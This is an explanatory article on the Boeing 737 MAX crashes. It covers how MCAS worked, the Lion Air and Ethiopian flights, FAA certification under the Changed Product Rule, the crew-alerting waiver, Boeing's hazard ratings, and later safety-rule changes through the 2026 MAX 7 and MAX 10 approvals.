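# The Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a case of ignored safety standards: what investigators found and what it means for deploying AI

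## The two crashes and how an airliner is approved

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner, the fourth generation of a design that dates from 1967. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approved it on 8 March 2017, and it began carrying passengers that May. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian carrier Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in a field outside Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both aircraft, a false sensor reading activated software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up. The MAX was then grounded for 20 months, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, and six official bodies investigated what had gone wrong.

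### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Boeing's rival Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737. There was little room for them because the 737 sits low to the ground, a design that dates from the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage in by hand. The previous generation's engines cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines further forward and higher up (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

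This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). With the nose already high, extra thrust pitched it up further, towards a stall, where the wing loses its lift. Test pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back in a tight, high-speed turn that they must fly for certification. The rules require a smooth response. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

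MCAS works when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack (AOA) is too high, it moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX has two AOA sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but the original MCAS used only one at a time.

The FAA (2020), in its review of the grounded aircraft, described why MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pilots can move the stabiliser with an electric trim switch on the control wheel. When a pilot released that switch, MCAS reset, and if the sensor still read high, it gave another nose-down command five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser a set amount from its current position, so uncorrected commands added up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column. Boeing had also made the individual commands larger in 2016,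 late in development.

### The two flights

Lion Air's trouble started before the fatal flight, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's national transport safety committee. After several flights with faulty speed and altitude displays, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left AOA sensor on 28 October 2018. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and nobody noticed. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two cutout switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain wrote up some of the warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention using the switches.

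The next morning's crew therefore did not know that the previous crew had used the switches to regain control, and neither the flight manual nor their training covered MCAS. Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board. As the nose wheel lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, the standard warning of a stall, and it kept shaking for most of the flight. KNKT's log lists 21 MCAS commands in a little over five minutes. After each one, the crew trimmed the nose back up. For much of that time, the first officer was looking for and then reading out a checklist for unreliable airspeed. Then the captain handed him the controls. The first officer made shorter corrections, and the stabiliser moved gradually towards its nose-down limit. Within a minute he was pulling back on the column with 93 pounds of force while the aircraft dived. The recording ends just under twelve minutes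 after the start of the take-off run, and no one survived the crash.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board and no known faults. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. Just after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one never went above 15.3. When the flaps came up, MCAS ran for nine seconds, then ran again 13 seconds later. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and a third MCAS command had no effect on the stabiliser.

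That stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser at 2.3 units, down from 5.6 at take-off, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. The aircraft was also gathering speed. For two and a half minutes the pilots pulled back on their control columns, at times together. The switches were then moved out of the cutout position and the crew trimmed electrically. Five seconds after their last input, MCAS gave its fourth command. In 3.5 seconds the nose went from half a degree above the horizon to nearly eight degrees below it. The aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute after the command began, killing everyone on board.

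China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the MAX before the United States did. After the first crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive on cockpit procedure. After the second, it received satellite tracking data on 11 March and compared the flight path with that of the Lion Air flight. On 13 March, evidence from the wreckage indicated that the aircraft had been in a configuration that would have armed MCAS, and the FAA grounded the MAX that day.

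### The steps of approval

Regulators have to make several separate decisions to approve an airliner, some before it first carries passengers and some after. KNKT's report describes how the FAA handles most of them.

Approval starts with the design rules, which for large airliners are the airworthiness standards in Part 25 of the US aviation regulations. One requires that any failure which would prevent continued safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable". Another requires that pilots be able to pass smoothly from one flight condition to the next without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The manufacturer and the FAA agree at the outset which rules apply, and in which edition, because a new version of an old aircraft may keep some of the older ones. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in 2012 and settled the list of rules with the FAA in February 2014.

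Next, the manufacturer analyses the safety of each system. Its engineers work out what would happen if a function stopped working or worked when it should not, and assign each failure a hazard class based on how bad it would be. The class determines how rare the failure has to be and how much proof the FAA will want. For a catastrophic failure, the guideline is odds of one in a billion or less. The engineers then work upwards from the components to show that the finished system meets the target. Boeing and its suppliers do this work and the FAA reviews it, but under an arrangement called delegation, Boeing employees do much of the reviewing on the FAA's behalf.

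If the analyses and flight tests satisfy the FAA, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design. For the MAX, the FAA amended the certificate it had issued for the first 737 in 1967. Other countries then validate the FAA's decision. Indonesia sent a team to Boeing's Renton plant for ten days in April 2017, at the same time as Malaysia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. MCAS came up in the briefings. Indonesia finished its validation in May, two months after the FAA had completed a certification that took about five years.

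The FAA also decides how much training pilots need to move from the old version to the new. For the MAX, Boeing aimed for Level B training, which requires no simulator session and so costs airlines much less.

Each new aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The Lion Air aircraft had held one since 15 August 2018. This check does not reassess the design, so an aircraft that matches a flawed design can still pass.

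The last step begins when the type enters service and has no end date. The FAA collects safety data, estimates the risk from any fault that emerges, and can order a change by issuing an airworthiness directive or can ground the fleet. Airlines and repair shops also have duties, such as keeping each aircraft fit to fly and recording its defects.

### Who investigated, and what they could see

The countries where the aircraft crashed ran the two investigations. Under international rules, such investigations aim to prevent further accidents, and both reports state that they do not intend to assign blame. KNKT had the flight recorders, maintenance records, simulator tests and Boeing's account of its own hazard analysis, and it listed nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019) summarises them in *Lion Air Flight 610* by saying that Boeing was the catalyst, but the disaster would not have happened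 without the other factors. The Ethiopian bureau read its recorders in France with French help and published its report in December 2022. It named a single probable cause, the repeated MCAS commands that resulted from the false sensor reading.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations to the FAA, but does not regulate anyone. One of its certification specialists wrote a report that is an appendix to KNKT's. The NTSB also took part in the Ethiopian inquiry, representing the US as the country where the aircraft was designed and built. It did not accept the Ethiopian result and, in an "unusual step", the NTSB (2022) published comments that the Ethiopian bureau had left out of its report. It objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to how the pilots performed. A month later, the NTSB (2023) published its concerns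 about several of the report's findings.

The other three inquiries focused on the approval process and its oversight. The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose specialists came from NASA and ten aviation authorities (the FAA and nine foreign ones). Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led it. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), is based on briefings from FAA and Boeing staff and two weeks reviewing certification documents that Boeing held. The report covers only the flight control system. The team reported to the FAA's head of aviation safety, though it sharply criticized FAA practice.

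The FAA is part of the Transportation Department, whose Inspector General audits it. In June 2020, the Inspector General published a timeline that runs from the certification work to the FAA's actions after the Lion Air crash. It includes formal actions the FAA had opened against Boeing.

The House committee saw more of what people inside Boeing and the FAA wrote to one another than the other investigators did. Over 18 months it held five hearings, conducted about two dozen interviews, heard from whistleblowers and collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The Democratic majority's staff wrote its report, which argues for new legislation, sometimes in heated language. But the footnotes cite emails and test records by date and often by document number. Many of those documents are public, so readers can often check the findings themselves, though others are only "on file with the Committee".

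### A compliant aircraft?

The House report blames Boeing for failures in designing the MAX and the FAA for failures in overseeing Boeing. It also notes that both have suggested the certification complied with FAA regulations. It concludes that if a compliant aircraft model can crash twice in under five months, the regulatory system must be broken.

Boeing and the FAA both had an interest in saying the aircraft complied, but the committee's next sentence treats their suggestion as a fact. If the aircraft failed to meet a requirement, the problem there was enforcement, and better rules would not have helped. If it met them all, the rules themselves need attention. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives some support to the view that the rules need attention. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the process for changed designs, and it warned that with complex systems "compliance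 with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". But it did not find that the aircraft met every requirement, and it had concerns about how consistently the FAA interpreted some of them.

So the question has to be put to one requirement at a time. There are four possible answers when a safeguard fails:

- a broken rule: a requirement applied, and someone violated it;
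- a waived rule: the regulator or the legislature granted an exception from the requirement;
- a rule met on paper: someone formally satisfied the requirement with an analysis or test that did not establish safety;
- a missing rule: no requirement forbade the harmful act or omission.

Several of these problems can occur together, as they did with Lion Air's replacement sensor. Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair shop, had rebuilt the sensor in 2017. The shop's manual allowed substitute test equipment if a document showed that it was equivalent to the recommended kind. Xtra had the document, which was based on a comparison of specifications, but it had no written instructions for using the equipment, and it sent the sensor out miscalibrated. The shop seems to have met this rule only on paper. It also broke a rule by not keeping records that its own manual required, which was part of the reason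 the FAA later revoked its certificate. A rule was missing too, because the sensor's repair manual did not include a final independent check for this kind of error until after the crash. No waiver was involved, though the FAA did grant the MAX an exception from one security requirement unrelated to the crashes.

It is harder to tell whether the engineer in Denpasar broke a rule when he tested the sensor's installation. The FAA's review states that the procedure, done correctly, catches a miscalibrated sensor, which suggests he did not follow it. But he did not record the readings, and KNKT found that photographs he supplied as proof showed a different aircraft. KNKT could not determine whether he had done the test properly.

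## Deciding which rules a changed design must meet

A completely new airliner has to meet the latest version of each design rule. Section 21.101 of the US aviation regulations, known as the Changed Product Rule, sets out when a new version of an old airliner may meet earlier versions of those rules instead.

### How the Changed Product Rule works

When a manufacturer changes an aircraft design, the changed parts and any parts the change affects must by default meet the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies for approval. The manufacturer can ask to use an older version of a rule, though not one older than the existing aircraft had to meet. The Joint Authorities Technical Review lists the grounds for this: the change is not significant, it does not affect the part in question, meeting the latest version would add nothing material to safety, or meeting it would be impractical. The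 FAA must also consider the older version adequate.

A bigger change, which the regulations call "substantial", requires a new type certificate, and the manufacturer can then no longer use these exceptions. The FAA's guidance on what counts as substantial mostly covers large structural changes, and changes to software or to the crew's tasks do not count.

In June 2012 Boeing sent the FAA a paper listing 201 significant changes between the MAX and the previous generation of 737. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 94 of these were to the aircraft's systems, 56 to the airframe, 36 to propulsion and 15 to payload. Boeing briefly mentioned MCAS as one of several software changes. Three weeks later the FAA found that the MAX was a "significant product level change", so the current rules applied wherever Boeing did not qualify for an exception.

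Boeing qualified for exceptions to about 40 regulations, and the final list of rules for the MAX mixed versions from 1967, 2012 and the years in between. After the crashes, an FAA web page described the MAX as having only "minor changes" from its predecessor, which is hard to reconcile with what the agency had found in 2012.

### The case for keeping old rules, and the case against

Parts that have flown for decades have a service record that a new design lacks. If every update to an old airliner meant approving the whole aircraft again, manufacturers would have a reason to delay updates, including those that improve safety, and airlines would keep flying the older versions. The rule also makes old designs meet some newer requirements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that many parts of the 737 had to do so each time the FAA amended the aircraft's certificate.

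After the crashes, a special committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts whether a new type certificate would have made the MAX safer, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft told a Senate committee in June 2020 that their answer was "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing avoid safety rules introduced since 1967. The engineer seems to be right about the rules, since with a new certificate Boeing could not have used the Changed Product Rule to avoid the current rule on cockpit alerts. The experts may still have been right that the FAA would not have examined MCAS more closely.

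The rule can miss unchanged parts that a change depends on, and the angle-of-attack sensors are the clearest example. The MAX used the same sensors as the previous generation, and none of Boeing's changes affected how they worked. Certification covers changes and the areas they affect, so it did not focus on the sensors, even though MCAS depended on them. Engineers had to ask what each change would affect, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also require them to ask what could affect the change.

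The investigators also objected that Boeing presented its changes one at a time, each against its own regulation, although the rule was meant to start from the whole aircraft. The FAA had not clearly defined key words such as "substantial", "affect" and "material", and its own officials disagreed about how to apply the rule. It also had no test for deciding when an old design can no longer take in new safety features. A manufacturer can therefore keep updating a 1967 design for as long as it can justify each exception. Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, so these are mainly criticisms of the rule itself.

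### The exception from the crew-alerting rule

Regulation 25.1322 covers how an aircraft warns its pilots that something is wrong. The current version requires the more urgent alerts to reach pilots through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, and requires the design to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. Since 1982, new airliners have commonly had a central system that displays faults and helps the crew decide which to deal with first, but the 737 had never had one. Boeing calls its system EICAS (Engine Indicating and Crew Alerting System).

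On 14 June 2012, about two weeks before Boeing sent the FAA its list of changes, a Boeing employee gave an internal presentation on the risk that regulators would require EICAS on the MAX. The House committee obtained the slides. The presenter acknowledged that the 737's existing alerts would not comply with the latest rule. Complying would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and a significant training burden for airlines that already flew 737s.

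The team planned to argue that compliance was impractical because it would cost too much for the safety it added. The presenter noted that the argument depended on persuading the FAA that the safety gain was "not overwhelming". The team wanted the finance department's help with "how to structure our cost story". It also wanted the support of Boeing's authorized representatives, the employees who were supposed to act for the FAA.

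Boeing was allowed to argue about cost, since impracticality is one of the permitted grounds. But the team had chosen its conclusion before working out the figures, so the FAA had good reason to examine them closely. In February 2014 the agency noted that it might not agree with Boeing's reasoning for the exceptions, and that a major reason was to keep the cockpit similar to those of the existing fleet. It still accepted the argument that EICAS would be impractical and too expensive. The 737 remained the only airliner family Boeing was selling without EICAS.

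The exception covered only part of the regulation. The MAX meets several paragraphs of the latest version, and the FAA added separate conditions for others. But the certificate's data sheet, the public record of which rules an aircraft meets, does not make clear which paragraphs those are. The Joint Authorities Technical Review needed considerable background knowledge to work it out.

Some experts think EICAS might have reduced the two crews' confusion, according to the House committee. The NTSB warned in 2019 that several alerts at once add to pilots' workload and make it harder to pick the right procedure. That fits the Lion Air flight, where the first officer was busy with the airspeed checklist. A system that ranked the alerts might have directed him to the more urgent problem. However, EICAS could only have ranked faults that the aircraft had detected, and MCAS treated the false sensor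 reading as valid. EICAS also would not have stopped MCAS's nose-down commands.

The requirement to prevent inappropriate alerts may matter more. The Lion Air captain's stall warning was false, and the exception covered this requirement too.

The current alerting requirement applied to the MAX by default, but the FAA agreed to waive part of it for Boeing.

### The decision not to call MCAS a new function

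The alerting rule also threatened Boeing's plans for pilot training. On 4 May 2013 Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for the MAX, emailed senior colleagues a list of 14 open issues. One was keeping training for existing 737 pilots to 16 hours or less at Level B, an aim that a sales contract also rewarded. Teal raised concerns about how Boeing would deal with the alerting rule and about an autopilot change that MCAS had made necessary.

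Later that month, a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. According to an entry in Boeing's compliance database dated 21 May, the problem was the cost of "every new buzzword", since each one meant changes to manuals and training. The proposed solution was to drop the name and treat MCAS as part of "revised speed trim", after the speed trim function on earlier 737s, which also moves the stabiliser automatically.

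The meeting is often dated to June because its minutes were emailed on 7 June. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function, there might be a "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, and to make sure that a presentation to the European regulator matched this description. One of Boeing's authorized representatives agreed to the plan.

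Boeing disputes the committee's reading. In September 2020 one of its lawyers wrote to the committee that employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS many times, by name, and had described it as new. The House committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, that MCAS is technically part of the speed trim system, and that no senior officials attended the meeting. Boeing had also already treated an earlier MCAS, on a military tanker based on its 767, as a "speed trim-type function", according to a document quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing Fought Lion Air On Proposed MAX Simulator Training Requirement*. So the description was not false. The problem is the group's reason for choosing it, which is clear from the minutes.

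MCAS did not get an issue paper, the document in which the FAA and a manufacturer settle how to handle something the standard rules do not cover well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that Boeing should have presented MCAS as new, because it differed in important ways from the tanker version. MCAS also used the stabiliser, which normally trims the aircraft, to change how the control column felt in the pilot's hands, a use the regulations had never accounted for.

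The team believes that an issue paper would probably have led the FAA to see that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column, as it did in both crashes. That judgement was made in hindsight, however. The team blamed the missing paper on information about MCAS reaching separate groups in fragments, and did not trace it to the 2013 meeting.

No regulation specified when Boeing had to call a function new, so its choice of words is a case of a missing rule. A second relevant regulation, 25.1302, requires a manufacturer to show that trained crews can safely use the cockpit equipment, both individually and in combination. The MAX's data sheet implied that the whole aircraft complied, but Boeing had not identified MCAS as needing to comply and no one assessed it, so the rule was met only on paper.

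### The alerting rule after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which changed who checks a manufacturer's work and also covered cockpit alerts. From 27 December 2022, the FAA could not approve an airliner unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to do first. Boeing was still seeking approval for two more versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10, when that deadline arrived.

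Two days later, Congress changed the law. The U.S. Code now exempts any application that a manufacturer submitted before 27 December 2020. The wording names no aircraft, but Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* describes it as a waiver for the MAX 7 and MAX 10. So this rule was waived too, this time by Congress.

Congress attached conditions, which apply to every version of the MAX, including those already in service. Each aircraft must have two additions or their equivalents:

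- a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system", which calculates the angle from other flight data as a check on the sensors;
- a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings.

Boeing has to pay for both additions, which address the false readings and false stall warnings of the two flights. Neither ranks faults for the pilots, which was the purpose of the original requirement. The exemption does not apply to future designs. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the alerting requirement covers both new and amended certificates if the application was made on or after 27 December 2020, so Boeing could not avoid it on another new 737 by arguing that compliance was impractical.

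The FAA approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. The FAA (2026) said it had first required changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system. It had also required a redesigned engine anti-ice system, to stop the engine inlet from overheating and weakening the structure around it.

The MAX 10 seemed to be days from approval when a problem with its flight-management software held it up. *Boeing faces potential 737 Max 10 delay as FAA reviews software issue* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported on 26 September that pilots who broke off a landing might lose automated vertical guidance, adding to their work at a busy moment. The fault had emerged nearly two years earlier. Boeing told 737 operators about it in August, the same month the FAA approved the MAX 7 with the software in place. While its engineers worked on a permanent fix, Boeing reminded airlines how to switch the guidance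 back on.

The FAA convened a review board, decided the fault was not a safety concern, and approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. Losing guidance is much less dangerous than having software push the nose down. But until the fix arrives, handling the fault still depends on pilots noticing it and following a procedure.

*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes the aircraft as the first airliner approved under the full requirements of the 2020 law. Deliveries should begin in 2027, according to *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10* (Vasile, 2026).

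The approval also fixed the dates when the conditions that Congress set in 2022 take effect. From October 2027, the FAA cannot issue an airworthiness certificate for a newly built MAX without the two additions, and from October 2029 no one may operate a MAX that lacks them. The FAA plans to check that operators have modified MAX aircraft on the US register in time. Both aircraft that crashed were on foreign registers, where other regulators will largely be responsible for enforcing the change.

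## Rating how dangerous a failure would be

After the FAA and Boeing agreed which rules applied to the MAX, Boeing had to show that the aircraft met them. The most important rule for MCAS was regulation 25.1309, the system safety rule. The MAX had to meet the latest version of it.

Under this rule, the limit on how often a failure may occur depends on its hazard class.

| Hazard class | What the failure would do | Highest acceptable rate |
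|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduce safety margins or add a little to the crew's work | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly reduce safety margins or add significantly to the crew's work | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Overload the crew so badly that no one can rely on them to cope, or kill or seriously injure a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Kill many of those on board, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

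The FAA requires no calculation for a minor failure. According to KNKT's report on the Lion Air crash, only the two most severe classes of failure require a fault tree, a diagram of every combination of faults that could lead to the failure.

Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure must be very unlikely, and no single fault may cause one, however reliable the part. Designers therefore usually need a second sensor or computer to check the first. For less severe classes of failure, the design can rely on a single part if that part is reliable enough.

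### MCAS as Boeing first designed it

Boeing took the idea for MCAS from its military tanker but left out several of the tanker's protections. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the tanker's version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabiliser only once each time it was triggered, and had limited power to push the nose down. The tanker's pilots could also switch it off by pulling back on the stick. The MAX version used one sensor per flight, alternating between left and right, and could act repeatedly.

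At first MCAS had little power on the MAX either. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and it was meant for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely fly.

Boeing's engineers had to rate two opposite failures. The first was that MCAS might not work when needed, which they classed as minor. According to notes from a May 2014 meeting, losing MCAS would be minor if a light told the crew and major if nothing did. Boeing had considered a dedicated MCAS light but used the existing speed trim warning instead. The Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned the minor rating because the MAX needed MCAS to meet the handling rules, yet the rating meant that no one had to calculate whether MCAS was reliable enough for that purpose.

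The other possible failure, which occurred in both crashes, was MCAS pushing the nose down when it should not. According to KNKT's report, Boeing rated this "major" in ordinary flight. Boeing rated it "hazardous" in a tight turn, where the effect would be worse. In November 2012, after one of two test pilots in a simulator reacted too slowly, an engineer asked whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic", on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise the problem in time, but Boeing kept the "hazardous" rating.

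A failure rated hazardous may happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing met this limit by factoring in how rarely an airliner flies in extreme conditions. Boeing put that chance at 1 in 1,000 and multiplied it by the chance of the system failing, so the system met the limit if it failed less than once in 10,000 hours. The 1-in-1,000 figure came from FAA flight-test guidance. The review team thought the FAA had meant it for choosing which handling tests to fly, and said using it in this kind of calculation was not standard in the industry.

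On 17 December 2015, one of Boeing's authorized representatives emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether some check would catch a bad reading. MCAS was vulnerable, and Boeing did not fix it. Boeing had rated MCAS failures below "catastrophic", the only class that would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing's test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 the leaders of the MAX programme approved a version of MCAS that would work at those speeds too. A control surface produces less force in slower air, so MCAS had to move the stabiliser further, and Boeing raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

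The House committee cites Boeing's own requirement sheets for both figures, and the flight data match the second. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a movement of 2.5 degrees takes a little over nine seconds. The first MCAS command on the Ethiopian flight lasted nine seconds, whereas under the original limit it would have stopped after about two.

The redesign also removed a safeguard. According to the committee, the first version of MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force (the extra load felt in a tight turn) were high. A slow approach to a stall involves no extra g-force, so the redesign dropped the g-force requirement to let MCAS work at low speed. A false angle-of-attack reading was then enough to activate it in ordinary flight.

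Boeing did not redo its safety analysis for the more powerful version of MCAS. It had analysed Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed settings. Revision D added low-speed settings, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

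Boeing's reason was that high speed was the critical case. The same stabiliser movement does have a stronger effect at high speed, but at low speed the movement could now be four times as large, and an aircraft that starts to dive gains speed.

The analysis of the sensors had a similar gap. Boeing had examined the worst case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. It had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it saw no need to update the analysis when it added MCAS. But two sensors very rarely fail together, and one failing alone is much more common. Before MCAS, a single false reading set off warnings that confused the crew. With MCAS, it also moved the stabiliser, but no one reassessed how dangerous a single false reading had become.

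### The warnings of June 2016

On 13 June 2016, a test pilot flying a low-speed manoeuvre found that MCAS was working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. The engineer who had asked about single-sensor failure in 2015 saw in the flight data that MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate. One of the test pilots entered the problem in Boeing's fault-tracking system on the engineer's recommendation.

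On 15 June an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. The reply on 20 June was that it probably wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up in "a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position, as happened to the Lion Air crew.

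A review group met on 22 June and raised the angle at which MCAS would trigger, so that it would no longer interfere with the manoeuvre the pilot had been flying. The group also discussed a false high reading. It noted that other systems, such as the stall warning, would react to the same fault, and judged MCAS "small in comparison". It decided against a redesign or further flight tests.

Boeing later told the House committee that its experts and pilots had considered repeated activation caused by a faulty sensor and had judged that crews could handle it with well-understood techniques. So Boeing had thought of the failure behind both crashes more than two years before the first. Its judgment assumed that pilots would fully correct the trim after each command, which would make a second command no worse than the first. Without full correction, the commands would add up. In a simulator, the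 Lion Air investigators found that two uncorrected commands made the control column too heavy to move.

In a presentation to the FAA in December 2018, Boeing acknowledged that it had recorded the group's reasoning in an email summary of the meeting, not in the certification documents.

### A function that no one assessed as a whole

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function. Its safety analyses were spread over several documents, some of them carried over from the previous generation of 737 without enough checking. The team expected someone to have followed the function from the sensor reading to what the pilots would face, even without a separate safety report for MCAS, but no one had.

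The order of work may have contributed. A hazard assessment should come early enough to change the design, but the team had the impression that Boeing used its assessments to record a design it had already settled on. For MCAS, Boeing relied first on pilots to deal with the hazard, although its own instructions told engineers to try to remove a hazard or protect against it in the design before relying on pilots.

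Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told committee staff in 2020 that when he approved MCAS, he did not know it depended on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. FAA staff who reviewed the paperwork after the Lion Air crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood how the whole system worked from the safety assessment.

### How the rating decided the design

Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. This figure is invented. News organisations have counted between 140 and 216 reports of damaged or faulty sensors over periods of 15 years or more, but those counts do not give a rate without the number of hours flown.

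If the resulting failure is rated "major", the limit is 1 in 100,000 hours, which the sensor just meets. If it is "hazardous", the sensor's failure rate is 100 times too high, though it passes comfortably with Boeing's 1-in-1,000 credit for extreme conditions. If it is "catastrophic", the rate is 10,000 times too high, and relying on a single sensor would not be allowed anyway.

The right class depends on what the crew does. If every crew recovers, a false reading never causes a crash. Now suppose that 1 crew in 100 does not recover:

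1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

That is one crash in 10 million flight hours, 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. A fleet flying a million hours a year would have ten false readings a year and a crash about once a decade. With this sensor, MCAS would meet the limit of one crash in a billion flight hours only if no more than 1 crew in 10,000 failed to recover. MCAS responded to a false reading on three flights, and two of the crews did not recover. Three flights are far too few to estimate a rate, but they make a rate as low as 1 in 10,000 look very unlikely.

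If MCAS acted only when two sensors agreed, and the sensors failed independently, the chance of both giving a false high reading in the same hour would be 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit for a catastrophic failure. The true chance would be higher because real sensors can share a cause of failure, such as ice, but the second sensor would still make a false activation much less likely. The MAX already had two sensors, but the rating Boeing chose did not require MCAS to use both.

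### Met on paper

This is the clearest case so far of a rule met on paper. The system safety rule applied in full and covered exactly this kind of failure. Boeing assigned the failure a class, and the design met the limit for that class. But the class was wrong, and Boeing had not analysed the version of MCAS that went into service. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS. According to the House committee, the draft identified gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no "noncompliances".

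There is also a reasonable argument that Boeing broke the rule. Regulation 25.1309 required the analysis to consider the warnings a crew would receive and the action they would have to take. The NTSB found that Boeing had not evaluated all the alerts that would come with a false sensor reading. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought MCAS and related features might amount to a stall identification system, which, under FAA guidance, a single fault must not set off. It asked the FAA to look into this but did not reach a conclusion itself.

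Boeing fell short of its own requirements for MCAS, which stated that the system must not interfere with recovery from a dive. In October 2019 John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told the committee that MCAS had put the aircraft into a dive the crews could not recover from.

### The repaired MCAS

Boeing corrected the main faults in software. According to the FAA, the new version differs from the old in these ways:

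- MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, and a false reading from one should no longer activate it.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value.
- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the nose with the column.

With two sensors, the software can detect that they disagree but cannot determine which one is right. Doing nothing is safer in that case, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS.

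The FAA and Boeing also carried out the integrated safety analysis that had been missing, and found that a very rare fault in a flight control computer could move the stabiliser by itself. The aircraft's safety would then depend on how quickly the pilots reacted. Boeing made the two computers monitor each other to detect and stop any such faulty command. No one had identified this fault as a cause of either crash, which suggests that the original analysis had missed other problems besides the sensor.

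The FAA kept responsibility for approving all MCAS changes. By August 2020, its staff had spent more than 60,000 hours on the review.

### The 2024 revision of the rule

The system safety rule was overdue for revision. An advisory group had recommended in 2001 that the FAA change it. Europe adopted the recommended changes on 17 October 2003, according to a standards database run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The FAA did not, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained in 2019 that manufacturers could still rely on "geriatric guidance".

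On 27 August 2024, the FAA finally published *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardises how manufacturers assess the safety of an airliner's systems, including its flight controls. It published new guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), three days later. The change addressed four long-standing NTSB recommendations from three accident investigations, according to Aviation Daily's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024).

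The revised regulation sets a separate limit for each of the three most severe hazard classes. It also turns the ban on single faults that cause a catastrophe from guidance into law. The FAA already had a rule of this kind for aircraft wiring, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *System safety*.

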